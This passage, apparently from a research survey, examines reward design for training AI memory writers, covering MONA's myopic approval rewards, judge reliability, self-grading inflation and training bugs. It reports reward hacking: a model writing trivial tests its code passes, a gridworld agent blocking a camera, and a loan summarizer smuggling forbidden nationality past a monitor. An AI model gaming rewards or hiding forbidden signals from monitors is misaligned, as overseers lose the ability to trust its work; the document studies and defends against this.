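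Computing the entropy itself doesn't require a correct answer, but the model knows the question from the start. For each turn, training also averages the advantages from that turn through the last one, so a write gets credit for the clarity of later memories as well as its own.

### Rubrics for individual users

The information worth storing in memory varies from user to user. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, compare successful and failed runs to produce a written rubric for each user, covering completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. Part of the rubric is the same for all users, and part is personal. For one user whose tastes change often, the personal part treats any preference older than two conversations as out of date.

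The final answer still determines whether training reinforces or discourages a run. In successful runs, a frozen copy of the writer reads the rubric, and tokens that the rubric makes more likely get extra credit:

$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[1 + \lambda\, g_t\, m_t\,(w_t - 1)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the run's advantage and $w_t$ reflects how strongly the rubric supports token $t$. The gate $g_t$ prevents any reduction in credit, and $m_t$ lowers the extra credit for text the writer copied from the old memory. With the published settings, the extra credit for a token is at most 14%.

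On PersonaMem's shorter histories, the method scored 76.8, compared with 62.2 without the rubric weighting and 70.3 with only the common rubric. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, so it needs replication. Applying the rubric to failed runs too reduced the score to 57.2, and preventing useful checks from spreading between users reduced it to 54.1. Both scores are below 62.2, so a poor rubric can be worse than none.

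The token scores don't use the answer to the current question, but the rubric contains lessons from earlier answers, and the current answer determines the direction of training. Personal rubrics helped users with stable preferences most, while accuracy fell by 4.4 points for users who interacted often and changed their preferences quickly.

### Which scores are independent of the future

| Method | What the score for a write uses | Changes with later questions or events? |
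|---|---|---|
| SumOne, from Zhang and colleagues | The history being summarized and the context kept | No |
| TRUSTMEM's verifier, from Yang and colleagues | The new text and the old bank | No, but the total reward also includes later answers |
| MemBuilder's session quizzes, from Shen and colleagues | Questions written from the session and older entries | No |
| DeltaMem, from Zhang and colleagues | A reference bank | Not with questions, but partly with events |
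| *CoACT* | The agent's next action | Yes |
| *TRACER* | Tool calls after the write | Yes |
| Belief entropy, from Liu and colleagues | The known question, later memories and the final answer | Yes |
| Recall gain, from Shi and colleagues | The correct answer | Yes |
| *InfoMem* | The correct answer | Yes |
| All-in-One Memory, from Wang and colleagues | The correct answer, the evidence and the whole run | Yes |
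| Personal rubrics, from Han and colleagues | The final answer and lessons from earlier runs | Yes |

DeltaMem is a borderline case because its data generator links related events and chooses an early memory that later events will revise, so the reference for an early session can contain a hint about what will matter later. Hy-Memory's per-chunk probes are the reverse of the recall-gain reward, since their questions come from the chunk itself but the reader answers them only at the end of the window.

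With recorded sessions, using the later answer to score a write often helps, because the answer shows which details mattered. But doing so extends the planning horizon to that answer, no matter how soon the trainer gives the reward.

In live sessions, a score that depends on what an agent or user does later can also give the writer an incentive to control that behaviour. A score based only on the source text and the old memory bank avoids this, provided that each write receives only its own score. If the trainer also adds the scores from later sessions, the writer could gain by leaving notes that make those sessions short and easy to summarize.

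### What a source-only score gives up

A score computed only from the source session can't show which details will be needed later. If a session contains ten facts and there is room for three, a recall score that weights them equally gives the same result for any three. A writer trained on later answers can learn that allergies come up more often than the weather. A designer could give allergies a higher weight in advance, but that requires a good guess about future use.

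Rewarding reconstruction also favors whatever takes up the most text. An allergy mentioned in ten tokens is about 2% of a 512-token block, so losing it barely changes the reward if the summary preserves the rest. This is less of a problem for an agent's work history, where a long error message may be what the agent needs.

Storing more facts improves recall but worsens compression, and changing the weight $\lambda$ on length can abruptly change how much the best policy stores. Suppose a 400-word session contains twenty facts, each taking ten words to record. Storing one more fact raises recall by $1/20 = 0.05$ and adds $\lambda \times 10/400 = 0.025\lambda$ to the length penalty. The best policy is to store all twenty facts if $\lambda$ is below 2 and none if it is above 2. Real facts vary in length and importance, which makes the change more gradual, but a small increase in $\lambda$ can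 still remove many useful notes at once. Scoring recall within a fixed size limit is easier to control.

### Local, outcome and mixed rewards compared

Four of the methods have a version without the main local term. These are their average or headline scores, each on a different test:

| Method | Without the local term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTMEM's verifier | 58.7 | 66.3 |
| Recall gain, 6,400 documents | 63.3 | 66.1 |
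| Belief entropy | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| Personal rubrics | 62.2 | 76.8 |

All four improved, but each kept the final answer in the reward. Shi and colleagues also varied the balance between the final answer and the rewards for individual steps. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA as they added more irrelevant documents.

| Weight on the final answer | 50 documents | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
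| 1.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| 0.8 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 71.7 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| 0.2 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 45.7 | 52.0 |

Giving the step reward a weight of 0.2 improved performance, but a weight of 0.8 severely reduced it on long inputs. The step reward already used the correct answer, so missing information about the future didn't cause the drop. Taking useful notes involves more than storing the answer's words, particularly when a question requires several connected facts.

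None of these experiments compares a purely local reward with a purely outcome-based one on the same model and data. SumOne and DeltaMem show that a writer can improve without later questions, but not how much better or worse it would have done with them. Where questions are available, the evidence favours rewarding the writer mainly for the final answer, with a small local term added. A preservation check is a good first choice for that term because it catches mistaken deletions.

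## Rewarding a judge's forecast of usefulness instead of the outcome

An approval reward is a judge's forecast of how useful a memory write will be, made as soon as the writer makes the write. Later results don't change the reward. This approach tries to avoid two problems. Scores based only on the source text miss which facts the user will need later, and rewards based on later results reinforce any note that happens to produce those results, even if it doesn't record such facts.

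The main work on this idea is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in January 2025. They designed it for agents in general, to prevent multi-step reward gaming, in which an early step is harmless by itself but sets up a later one. One of their experiments has almost the same structure as a memory write.

### What MONA optimizes

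In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the best total of present and future reward:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

MONA drops the sum over future rewards and adds a forecast:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. Apart from $r^A$, this is ordinary training with a discount factor of zero, which teaches the agent nothing about preparing for the future. The agent therefore learns to prepare only in ways that the judge can foresee will help. In practice, the trainer splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs a normal update.

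The agent can still outperform the expert behind the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect from that point on, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert.

Their main theorem sets out which control incentives remain. When a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on the state $s_i$ that the action directly produces (the theorem numbers states this way) and on the two rewards for that action. It has none on the later states $s_{i+1},\dots,s_T$ or the later rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them, because the path

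$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

ends in a reward that counts towards $a_i$. The same path exists under MONA, but $r_j$ no longer counts.

For a memory writer, $s_i$ is the bank just after the write. Training gives the writer no incentive to influence later banks, later sessions or the user's later behaviour, except where the judge approves of that influence. But the writer still has an incentive to write whatever wins the judge's approval.

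### Test writing and the blocked camera

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that made the code trivial to write. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did much worse on held-out tests.

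Both models received the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the test writing.

A small gridworld experiment varied the horizon. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and score twice. With accurate forecasts and a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. Noisy forecasts made the one-step agent less competent, so it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

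### The loan task

The experiment closest to memory writing involves loan applications. The model summarizes an application for a later step, in which it accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The summary corresponds to the memory bank, and the later step corresponds to the reader.

The model was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision labeled correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

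Ordinary training raised the model's score well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never found anything to penalize. To check whether nationality was responsible, the team changed the nationality in each application but nothing else, including the label. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about 0.4. So ordinary training, unlike MONA, had produced summaries that let a forbidden attribute influence the decision.

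The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still avoided mentioning it and still passed it on. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### When a frozen decision maker scores the summary

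The most important result for memory training came from changing how the approval was computed. The team kept the one-step optimization but stopped asking a judge about the summary. Instead, they gave each summary to a frozen model, had it make the loan decision, and used that decision's score as the summary's reward. The problem returned, and nationality again affected the decisions. Optimizing one step at a time gives little protection if the reward for that step is computed from what happens next.

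Most trained memory writers, including Memory-R1 from Yan and colleagues, get their reward from a frozen reader's answers. Such a writer can learn which text makes that particular reader more likely to give a rewarded answer.

However, the loan task is a weak comparison for questions with known answers about a fixed transcript. Its reward favoured something the designers didn't want. When the question is how many dogs the user has, the rewarded answer is the true one, and the most reliable way to get it is to record both dogs. A writer that hasn't seen the questions also can't aim its notes at particular answers. The loan result is therefore not a reason to stop training on such questions.

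The comparison is much closer in some other situations. Suppose an operator forbids the writer from storing health information, but that information would make some later questions easier to answer. This is like the loan task, with a filter in place of the monitor, and training on answers rewards the writer for getting health information past the filter. The comparison is also closer when the score is a live user's satisfaction or a completed request, since a note can raise either one without being true or helpful.

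The test recommended earlier, giving a writer's finished banks to a reader that took no part in training, can be hard to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained models' summaries to an untouched copy of Gemini. Early in training, the ordinary model's gaming worked nearly as well on this outside model as on itself, so good results with an outside reader don't prove that the notes are free of gaming. Later, the gaming depended more on the model's own second step. A large gap between the model's own results and the outside reader's doesn't prove a private code either, because the MONA model had a gap of about 50% simply from learning to make better decisions.

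### How much the approval may depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Each has a rough equivalent for memory:

| Source of the approval | Equivalent for a memory write |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts whether the step would help the judge finish the task | Would this entry help the judge, acting as the assistant? |
| The judge predicts the step's value if the agent continues | Would it help the assistant that will use the bank? |
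| A more powerful predictor makes the forecast | A stronger model predicts how later sessions will score |
| The judge finishes the task, and the result sets the approval | A frozen reader answers questions from the bank |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The trained assistant goes through simulated later sessions |
| The real outcome sets the approval | The result of the real later session |

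They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The third has a risk that is easy to overlook. A very good predictor might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score and therefore approve. Asking a memory judge to predict the score would risk the same problem, so the judge should instead say whether an entry would help the user and why.

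### An approval reward for memory writes

Applied to memory, these rules suggest the following design, which is a proposal and not a tested system. For each write, the judge sees:

- the new dialogue;
- the old entries that the writer saw, and any that the write changes or deletes;
- the exact change to the bank;
- a short description of the assistant's job, how the retriever works and how large the bank may grow.

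The judge can also see general statistics on what users ask about, as long as they come from other conversations and were fixed before training. It must not see the later sessions, the test questions, the reader's answers or what the retriever later returned. It is probably best to withhold the writer's argument for the write too. MONA allows the agent to explain itself, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to game the reward for a single step.

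The judge then lists needs that might arise later. For each need $k$, it estimates the chance $p_k$ that the need arises and the chance $u_k(M)$ that the assistant could meet it using bank $M$. The reward for write $t$ is the expected improvement:

$$r_t=\sum_k p_k\,\big[u_k(M_t)-u_k(M_{t-1})\big]$$

Take session 5 of the dog example, when the bank has one entry on Buddy's adoption and another on how the user enjoys walking him. With invented estimates, the judge's form might look like this:

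| Possible later need | Chance it arises | Old bank | Update adoption entry to two dogs | Delete both Buddy entries, add Scout | Keep both, add Scout separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many dogs the user has | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| What the user enjoys doing with Buddy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The new dog's name | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Approval reward** | | | **0.81** | **0.18** | **0.71** |

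The separate entry scores a little less on the first need because the retriever might return only one of the two. Writing nothing scores 0. If these three writes and writing nothing form a group of four rollouts, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.12, −0.71, +0.83 and −1.24. Training then reinforces both good writes and discourages the mistaken deletion in session 5, regardless of what the writer does in session 12. But in a group that contained only the deletion and writing nothing, the deletion would score higher and be reinforced, so a designer may want to give the loss of a valid fact extra weight.

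The trainer has to treat each write as a separate item, compare candidates that start from the same memory bank, and leave all later approvals out of the write's reward. As with local scores, adding up approvals across sessions would give the writer a reason to influence the later ones.

In *MemReader* (2026), a judge scores extracted memories for correctness, completeness and invented content by comparing them with a reference annotation. The judge checks whether an entry is accurate but doesn't forecast whether it will be useful, because the reference already determines what was worth keeping.

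### How good the judge has to be

Current evidence on judges is mixed. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 language models 2,400 pairs of memory histories and asked which history in each pair was better managed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 74.75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of dialogues, in which both histories led to a correct answer but one had skipped some updates, it picked the better history only 45.9% of the time. When the final results didn't show which history was better, judges also tended to favour whichever came first.

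These judges saw the final results, but an approval judge has to forecast usefulness without them, which is probably harder. But newer models did better than older ones in the same tests, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. Tang and colleagues also found that judges did better when each memory update had a short topic label, which is easy to add.

A judge's errors can do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or decline. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized that answer for that question only. But one judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused 98% of new questions of that kind. The loss didn't show up in overall accuracy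 or refusal rates.

If this carries over to memory, an occasional bad forecast would do little damage, but a judge that undervalues dietary needs, for example, could train a writer to leave them out for every user. It makes sense to check the judge's scores separately for each kind of fact before training, and to track how often the writer records each kind afterwards.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the gridworld's perfect forecasts with learned ones. One classifier estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of gaming, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates.

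| Training in the gridworld | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's data. The last row comes from a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting. It used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to game its reward. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence of safety. The second classifier also had to learn to recognize gaming, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't need to.

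### What an approval reward gives up

MONA does not prevent gaming that fits within one step. In the coding task, for instance, a model can write a program that looks up the expected output for each test. A memory writer could add "the user stressed that this is essential" to an ordinary fact if the judge tends to believe such claims. The judge can check them against the dialogue, but only if each step is small enough to check properly. One write, or the writes from one short session, is a reasonable size, but a rewrite of the whole bank is too large.

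The other drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the judge can't foresee. Outcome training might teach the model to add "puppy" and "pet" to the Scout entry because they help a keyword search find it, but a judge that hasn't been told how the retriever works would treat those words as clutter. Describing the retriever to the judge fixes that case, but there will be others that nobody thinks to describe. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and that MONA would probably never have learned.

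Partly for this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the advice may be out of date. They already made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden violations of a rule and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A memory bank with strict privacy rules could be such a case.

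Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose objections Farquhar and colleagues cite, doubts that short-sighted training brings much safety at all. To train a capable agent this way, the judge must predict which actions lead to good results, which is much harder than recognizing good results when they arrive. And an agent that learns to satisfy an accurate long-range forecast may do so by planning far ahead itself. In fact, for any approval function $A(s,a)$ there is an ordinary reward with the same best policy:

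$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a')$$

Ngo also argues that a judge able to foresee a plan in detail could be swayed by its manipulative parts. The usual reply is that a small mistake in an approval is less dangerous than one in an outcome reward, because an agent trained on outcomes will search for long plans that exploit the mistake.

For memory, Ngo's first point is the most convincing. On recorded conversations, a later answer takes little compute to produce and the writer has few ways to corrupt it, so replacing it with a forecast gives up good information for little extra safety. The case for approval is stronger in live sessions, where the outcome includes how a person reacted to what the notes led the assistant to do. Developers can still use the recorded answers to check the judge before training starts, by comparing its forecasts with how much each entry helped. But if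 they keep adjusting the judge until the trained writer scores well in live sessions, the outcomes will again influence the reward, though indirectly and more slowly.

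## Testing whether the writer has gamed its reward

The reward can rise because the notes are getting better, because the writer has found a way to score higher without improving them, or because the training software has a bug. The loan summaries that passed on applicants' nationality are a clear case of gaming in a task much like memory writing. Published cases in memory training itself are fewer and milder, and several of the exploits below are plausible but undocumented.

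### Storing everything

Omissions lower scores on questions about stored facts much more than clutter does. In a searchable bank, a useless entry does harm only when the retriever returns it ahead of a useful one, so a writer can save nearly everything it reads before the answers get worse. Clutter does more harm when the reader sees the whole memory, which may be why the writer that Tang and colleagues trained learned to keep its notes short without a length penalty.

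Fei and colleagues guard against overstorage in two ways when they train Hy-Memory's writer. The first is the trap probe, a question about something the writer should never save to the bank. Suppose the assistant says Scout is a lovely name, and a trap asks what the assistant thought of the name. The right answer is that the bank has no record of it. If the writer saved the compliment, the retriever will probably return it, the reader will repeat it, and the answer will score 0. In a chunk with three ordinary probes and one trap, that mistake lowers the probe score by 0.25. Shortening the entry doesn't help, because the reader can still repeat it.

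The training data has 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, and no chunk has more than one. So about 85% of all chunks, and 97% of those from coding conversations, have no trap. In those chunks, only the second safeguard, a penalty on the growth of the bank, discourages overstorage.

Let $g$ be the number of tokens the bank gains from a chunk, divided by the length of the chunk. Growth below a threshold $\ell$ is free, and the penalty reaches its maximum at a higher threshold $u$:

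$$x=\text{clip}\left(\frac{g-\ell}{u-\ell},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad \text{penalty}=\frac{e^{3x}-1}{e^{3}-1}$$

The thresholds differ between memory frameworks. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.6, a chunk of 1,000 tokens would give:

| Tokens added to the bank | $x$ | Penalty | After the weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.133 |
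| 600 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Halfway between the thresholds, the writer loses 0.055 points. Even the full penalty is smaller than the 0.33 points it gains by getting one more of three ordinary probes right. That seems right, since a missing fact usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. But the penalty stops rising at the upper threshold, so a writer that has passed it can add more text without losing more points.

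Fei and colleagues count tokens because a writer could get around a limit on the number of entries by making each one longer. They haven't yet tested how much the traps contribute.

Shen and colleagues compare the amount of text their writer stores with the amount Claude stored for the same session. For the searchable parts of the bank, they reduce the reward if the writer stores either much more or much less than Claude did. The penalty for storing much less discourages the writer from saving almost nothing, but the comparison assumes that Claude stored about the right amount.

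*CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) penalizes repeated entries and vague ones such as "lifelong learner". Adding either kind is an easy way to fill a memory bank, but the penalties don't prove that any writer did so.

The writer may be gaming its reward if the memory bank keeps growing while accuracy on held-out questions stays flat. Growth alone isn't proof, because Mem-α's trained writer kept twice as much text as before training and also answered more questions correctly.

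### Writing for the test

A writer can also learn to store what the training questions ask for, in the form that scores best. Suppose many questions ask for totals. An entry reading "The user spends $340 a month on the dogs" would then score as well as the three separate amounts and take less space. If the user later mentions that the $120 kennel fee was for the whole year, the reader can work out the correct monthly total of $230 only if the separate amounts were stored.

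*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests this kind of failure by leading a model to a wrong answer, compressing the interaction into a fixed-size memory, and then pointing out the error without supplying the right answer. The model repeated the wrong answer when the memory held the conclusion but not its source, and could recover when the memory held the source instead. Because the researchers chose what each memory kept, the experiment shows that keeping only the conclusion does harm, but not that reward training produces such memories. A survey, *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), also warns that policies trained on final answers "may exploit benchmark regularities", but presents this only as a risk.

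Scores on unfamiliar material give some evidence of narrow learning. Tang and colleagues trained their writer on scientific papers, where it raised the F1 score for grouping mentions of the same entity by 13.5 points over the untrained writer. On website privacy policies, with no further training, the gain was 0.8 points. The notes there were still about 30% shorter, so some of the training's effect carried over.

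Wang and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter writers on a task that requires exact labelled examples from earlier dialogue. The writer trained only on answers to factual questions scored 4.2. The other, whose reward also measured how much new information about the session each entry adds to the existing ones, scored 83.6. But the second system's entries also link back to the original dialogue, which its reader can consult, and large models with the same design scored 84 to 87 without any training. An 8-billion-parameter writer trained on answers alone scored 68.2. The links and the size of the model could explain much of the gap.

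The team's ablation on LongMemEval is cleaner, because all four versions use the same bank without links:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.25 |
| Answers only | 56.50 |
| New information only | 45.00 |
| Both | 67.00 |

Rewarding the writer only for new information made it perform worse than an untrained writer. A writer can always find something new to record, and much of it will never matter. Like the other local scores, this one worked best as a small addition to a reward for answers.

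The notes may also fit one reader too closely. Tang and colleagues trained their writer with one frozen reader, Qwen3-14B, and then gave its notes to six:

| Reader | F1 without memory | F1 with the writer's notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, used in training | 40.0 | 51.3 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | +10.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | +8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | +7.0 |
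| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | +5.5 |
| Nemo-12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | +2.7 |

All six readers did better with the notes than with no memory, so the notes aren't a code that only the training reader can use. The training reader gained the most, which could mean the notes are slightly fitted to that model. Because the comparison is with no memory, it doesn't show how much the writer's training helped each of the other five readers.

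When the team trained one model as both writer and reader, its notes raised F1 only from 44.7 to 44.9. The model had become much better at the task without notes. *MemLife* (2026) found a related pattern with memories of first-person video. Training the reader raised accuracy on the benchmark used for training but not on a second one, while training only the writer raised accuracy on both.

The writer can legitimately tailor entries to the retriever to some extent, since an entry that no search finds is useless. This becomes a problem when the writer pads entries with words that help only one search method find them.

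Guesses stored as facts are another plausible exploit. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes entries with no basis in the conversation from inferences that go too far, such as recording "User has anxiety disorder" after a much weaker remark. Errors like these occur in memory systems without any reward training, but a reward for correct answers can encourage them. Suppose the writer's guess is right 70% of the time, and the reader would otherwise answer "unknown" and score 0. Storing the guess as a fact then earns 0.7 on average. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the guess pays off whenever

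$$0.7-0.3c>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad c<2.33$$

So even with a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer, this guess would still gain points on average. Letting the writer mark an entry as an inference helps only if the reader also earns reward for expressing that uncertainty when it answers the questions.

### Pleasing the judge

The best-documented case of reward gaming in a memory system involves the reader rather than the writer. Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1's reader twice with PPO, once using a judge model's score as the reward and once using an exact match with the reference answer.

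| Reward for the reader | F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 33.69 | 23.36 | 63.58 |
| Exact match | 41.05 | 32.91 | 57.54 |

Each version did best on the kind of measure it was trained on. When asked whether John and James studied together, the exact-match reader answered "Yes". The judge-trained reader answered with a 22-word sentence that also mentioned their programming group and cited its memories as evidence. If the reference answer is "Yes", the long answer gets an F1 of about 0.09, although it is just as correct.

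It isn't clear that this counts as gaming. F1 penalizes length, so its fall doesn't show that the answers became less accurate. The judge's score rose by 6 points, which could mean that the answers improved or that the judge gives higher scores to answers with explanations. A second judge that ignores length, or a person marking a sample, could show which is true.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports clearer gaming, though outside memory training. Its models were trained to write the next turn of a conversation, and a small judge model supplied the reward. They produced very long replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Adding a reward based on length led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training.

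A memory writer can usually influence the judge only through the reader's answers. It could still game the reward by adding details that make them longer and more confident. The risk is greater when a judge scores the memory entries themselves, as in approval rewards and some local scores, because the writer then controls all the text being judged.

Fei and colleagues test their judge before training by giving it five artificial answers to each question: the reference, a paraphrase, a partial answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The first two should get full credit, the partial answer some, and the others none. In a pilot, paraphrases averaged 0.90, so the judge slightly undervalued correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. The test catches ordinary marking errors, but training will push the model towards exploiting unusual ones. It would make sense to add a long version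 of the wrong answer, one that lists several possibilities, and one that claims support from the user's own words.

### Self-grading and the Echo Gap

Some agents learn from grading their own work, without any change to the model. After each task, the agent stores the problem, its answer and its own score, and later retrieves similar episodes as examples to follow. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied this self-grading. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, though newer models may make this error less often.

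Let $U_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_i$ be the agent's grade. The inflation is $b_i=r_i-U_i$, and $n_i$ is how often the agent reuses the episode. The Echo Gap exists when

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i\mid U_i=0]>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Cov}(b_i,n_i\mid U_i=0)>0$$

Under the first condition, wrong episodes get grades that are too high on average. Under the second, the agent most often reuses the wrong episodes with the most inflated grades. Together, the two conditions create a feedback loop, because copying a bad example leads to new mistakes that the agent may also approve.

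Asadolahi and colleagues measured this loop in an agent that writes database queries in the language SQL. Its retriever ignored the grades, but the agent could see them and trusted the approved examples more. It approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. If $p$ is the share of approved episodes that are wrong, its error rate was roughly $e=0.32+0.38p$. The share then settles where

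$$p=\frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e+0.90\,(1-e)}$$

With no feedback, $e$ stays at 0.32 and $p$ is 0.28. With feedback, the equation gives 0.45. The observed share was 0.42, so the feedback made the bank much worse than the lenient grading alone would have.

An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model regrade the episodes. But its mistakes may resemble the agent's. Let $V_i$ be the checker's score and $\nu_i=V_i-U_i$ its error. What Asadolahi and colleagues call the Error-Independence Assumption requires $V$ to correlate strongly with $U$, and $\nu$ to have little correlation with $b$. They tested several checkers on 300 factual episodes:

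| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original inflation | Corrected grades' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Looking up evidence worked far better than adding judgments from more models. But this was an extreme test, because only 15 of the 144 episodes the agent had approved were correct.

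A checker can also help without being fully independent of the agent's mistakes. The team's proof splits the checker's error into $\beta b+\eta$, where $b$ is the original inflation and $\eta$ is unrelated to it. If the variance of $\eta$ is half that of $b$, the best correction removes 67% of the variance in the inflation when $\beta=0$, 33% when $\beta=0.5$ and none when $\beta=1$. This partial correction fits GPT-5.4's small improvement.

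For the SQL agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used signs of failure that require no reference answer. They looked for queries that crash or give different results when run twice, queries that return nothing when the question expects something, and queries that filter on a name missing from the question, which can happen when the agent copies a name from an old example. Of the episodes these signs flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes. The method, LUCID, lowers the grade of a flagged episode and leaves its text unchanged.

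They tested it on the 1,534 questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by querying databases, and averaged the results over two runs:

| Agent | Correct |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with its own grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with LUCID's corrections | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory was better than none, but it gave only about a third of the gain seen with corrected grades. LUCID led by 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

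The same problem can affect a trained memory writer if the same model, or a closely related one, also grades the answers. A model that wrongly infers that Scout replaced Buddy will delete Buddy's entry and then accept "one dog" as the right answer. Checking answers against the transcript is safer than having them graded again by the model or a larger version of it.

### Bugs that look like learning

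Fei and colleagues list faults in their training software that looked healthy until someone checked. Besides the lost chunk scores and the bank that failed to carry over, described earlier, these included:

| Fault | What it can look like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A command to read all entries returned only the first page | The writer has learned to stop adding entries | Test with a bank longer than one page |
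| The software saved failed writes as empty and marked them complete | The writer chose to store nothing | Retry the write and keep the failure out of the averages |
| The software treated badly formatted output as its own error | The writer makes fewer mistakes | Keep such output in training with a low reward |
| Requests from one rollout reached another | Ordinary noise in the rewards | Verify the bank and rollout on every request |
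| Simple text matching graded the meaning of answers | A plausible average reward | Use a judge with a written rubric |
| The training schedule omitted one memory set-up | Training covers every set-up | Compare the schedule with the intended list |
| The teacher model returned no word probabilities | Every request succeeded, but the writer learned nothing | Raise an error when they are missing |

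The formatting fault can lead to gaming. If the trainer drops badly formatted outputs from a group, the remaining rollouts have an average advantage of zero, and the dropped ones get no adjustment. On a difficult chunk, a poor but valid write gets a negative advantage, while a malformed one is not penalised. Training can therefore make malformed output relatively more likely on the chunks where the writer does badly, and the average reward of the remaining outputs will rise. Fei and colleagues' rule is that a bad action must get a low reward, and that a software failure must never count as the writer's behaviour.

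### An order for the checks

The checks below start with those that could make the later results meaningless. All of them need the untrained writer's results for comparison.

1. Test the pipeline with dummy writers. One stores nothing, one stores everything, and one supplies the bank from an unrelated conversation. The unrelated bank should score no better than the empty one. If an empty bank scores well, the reader is answering from its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues met a related problem when their reader overrode facts planted in the dialogue.
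2. Track the size of the bank after every session, in tokens as well as entries, and plot it beside accuracy on held-out questions. Record how much text each session adds and deletes, since a steady total can hide heavy deletion.
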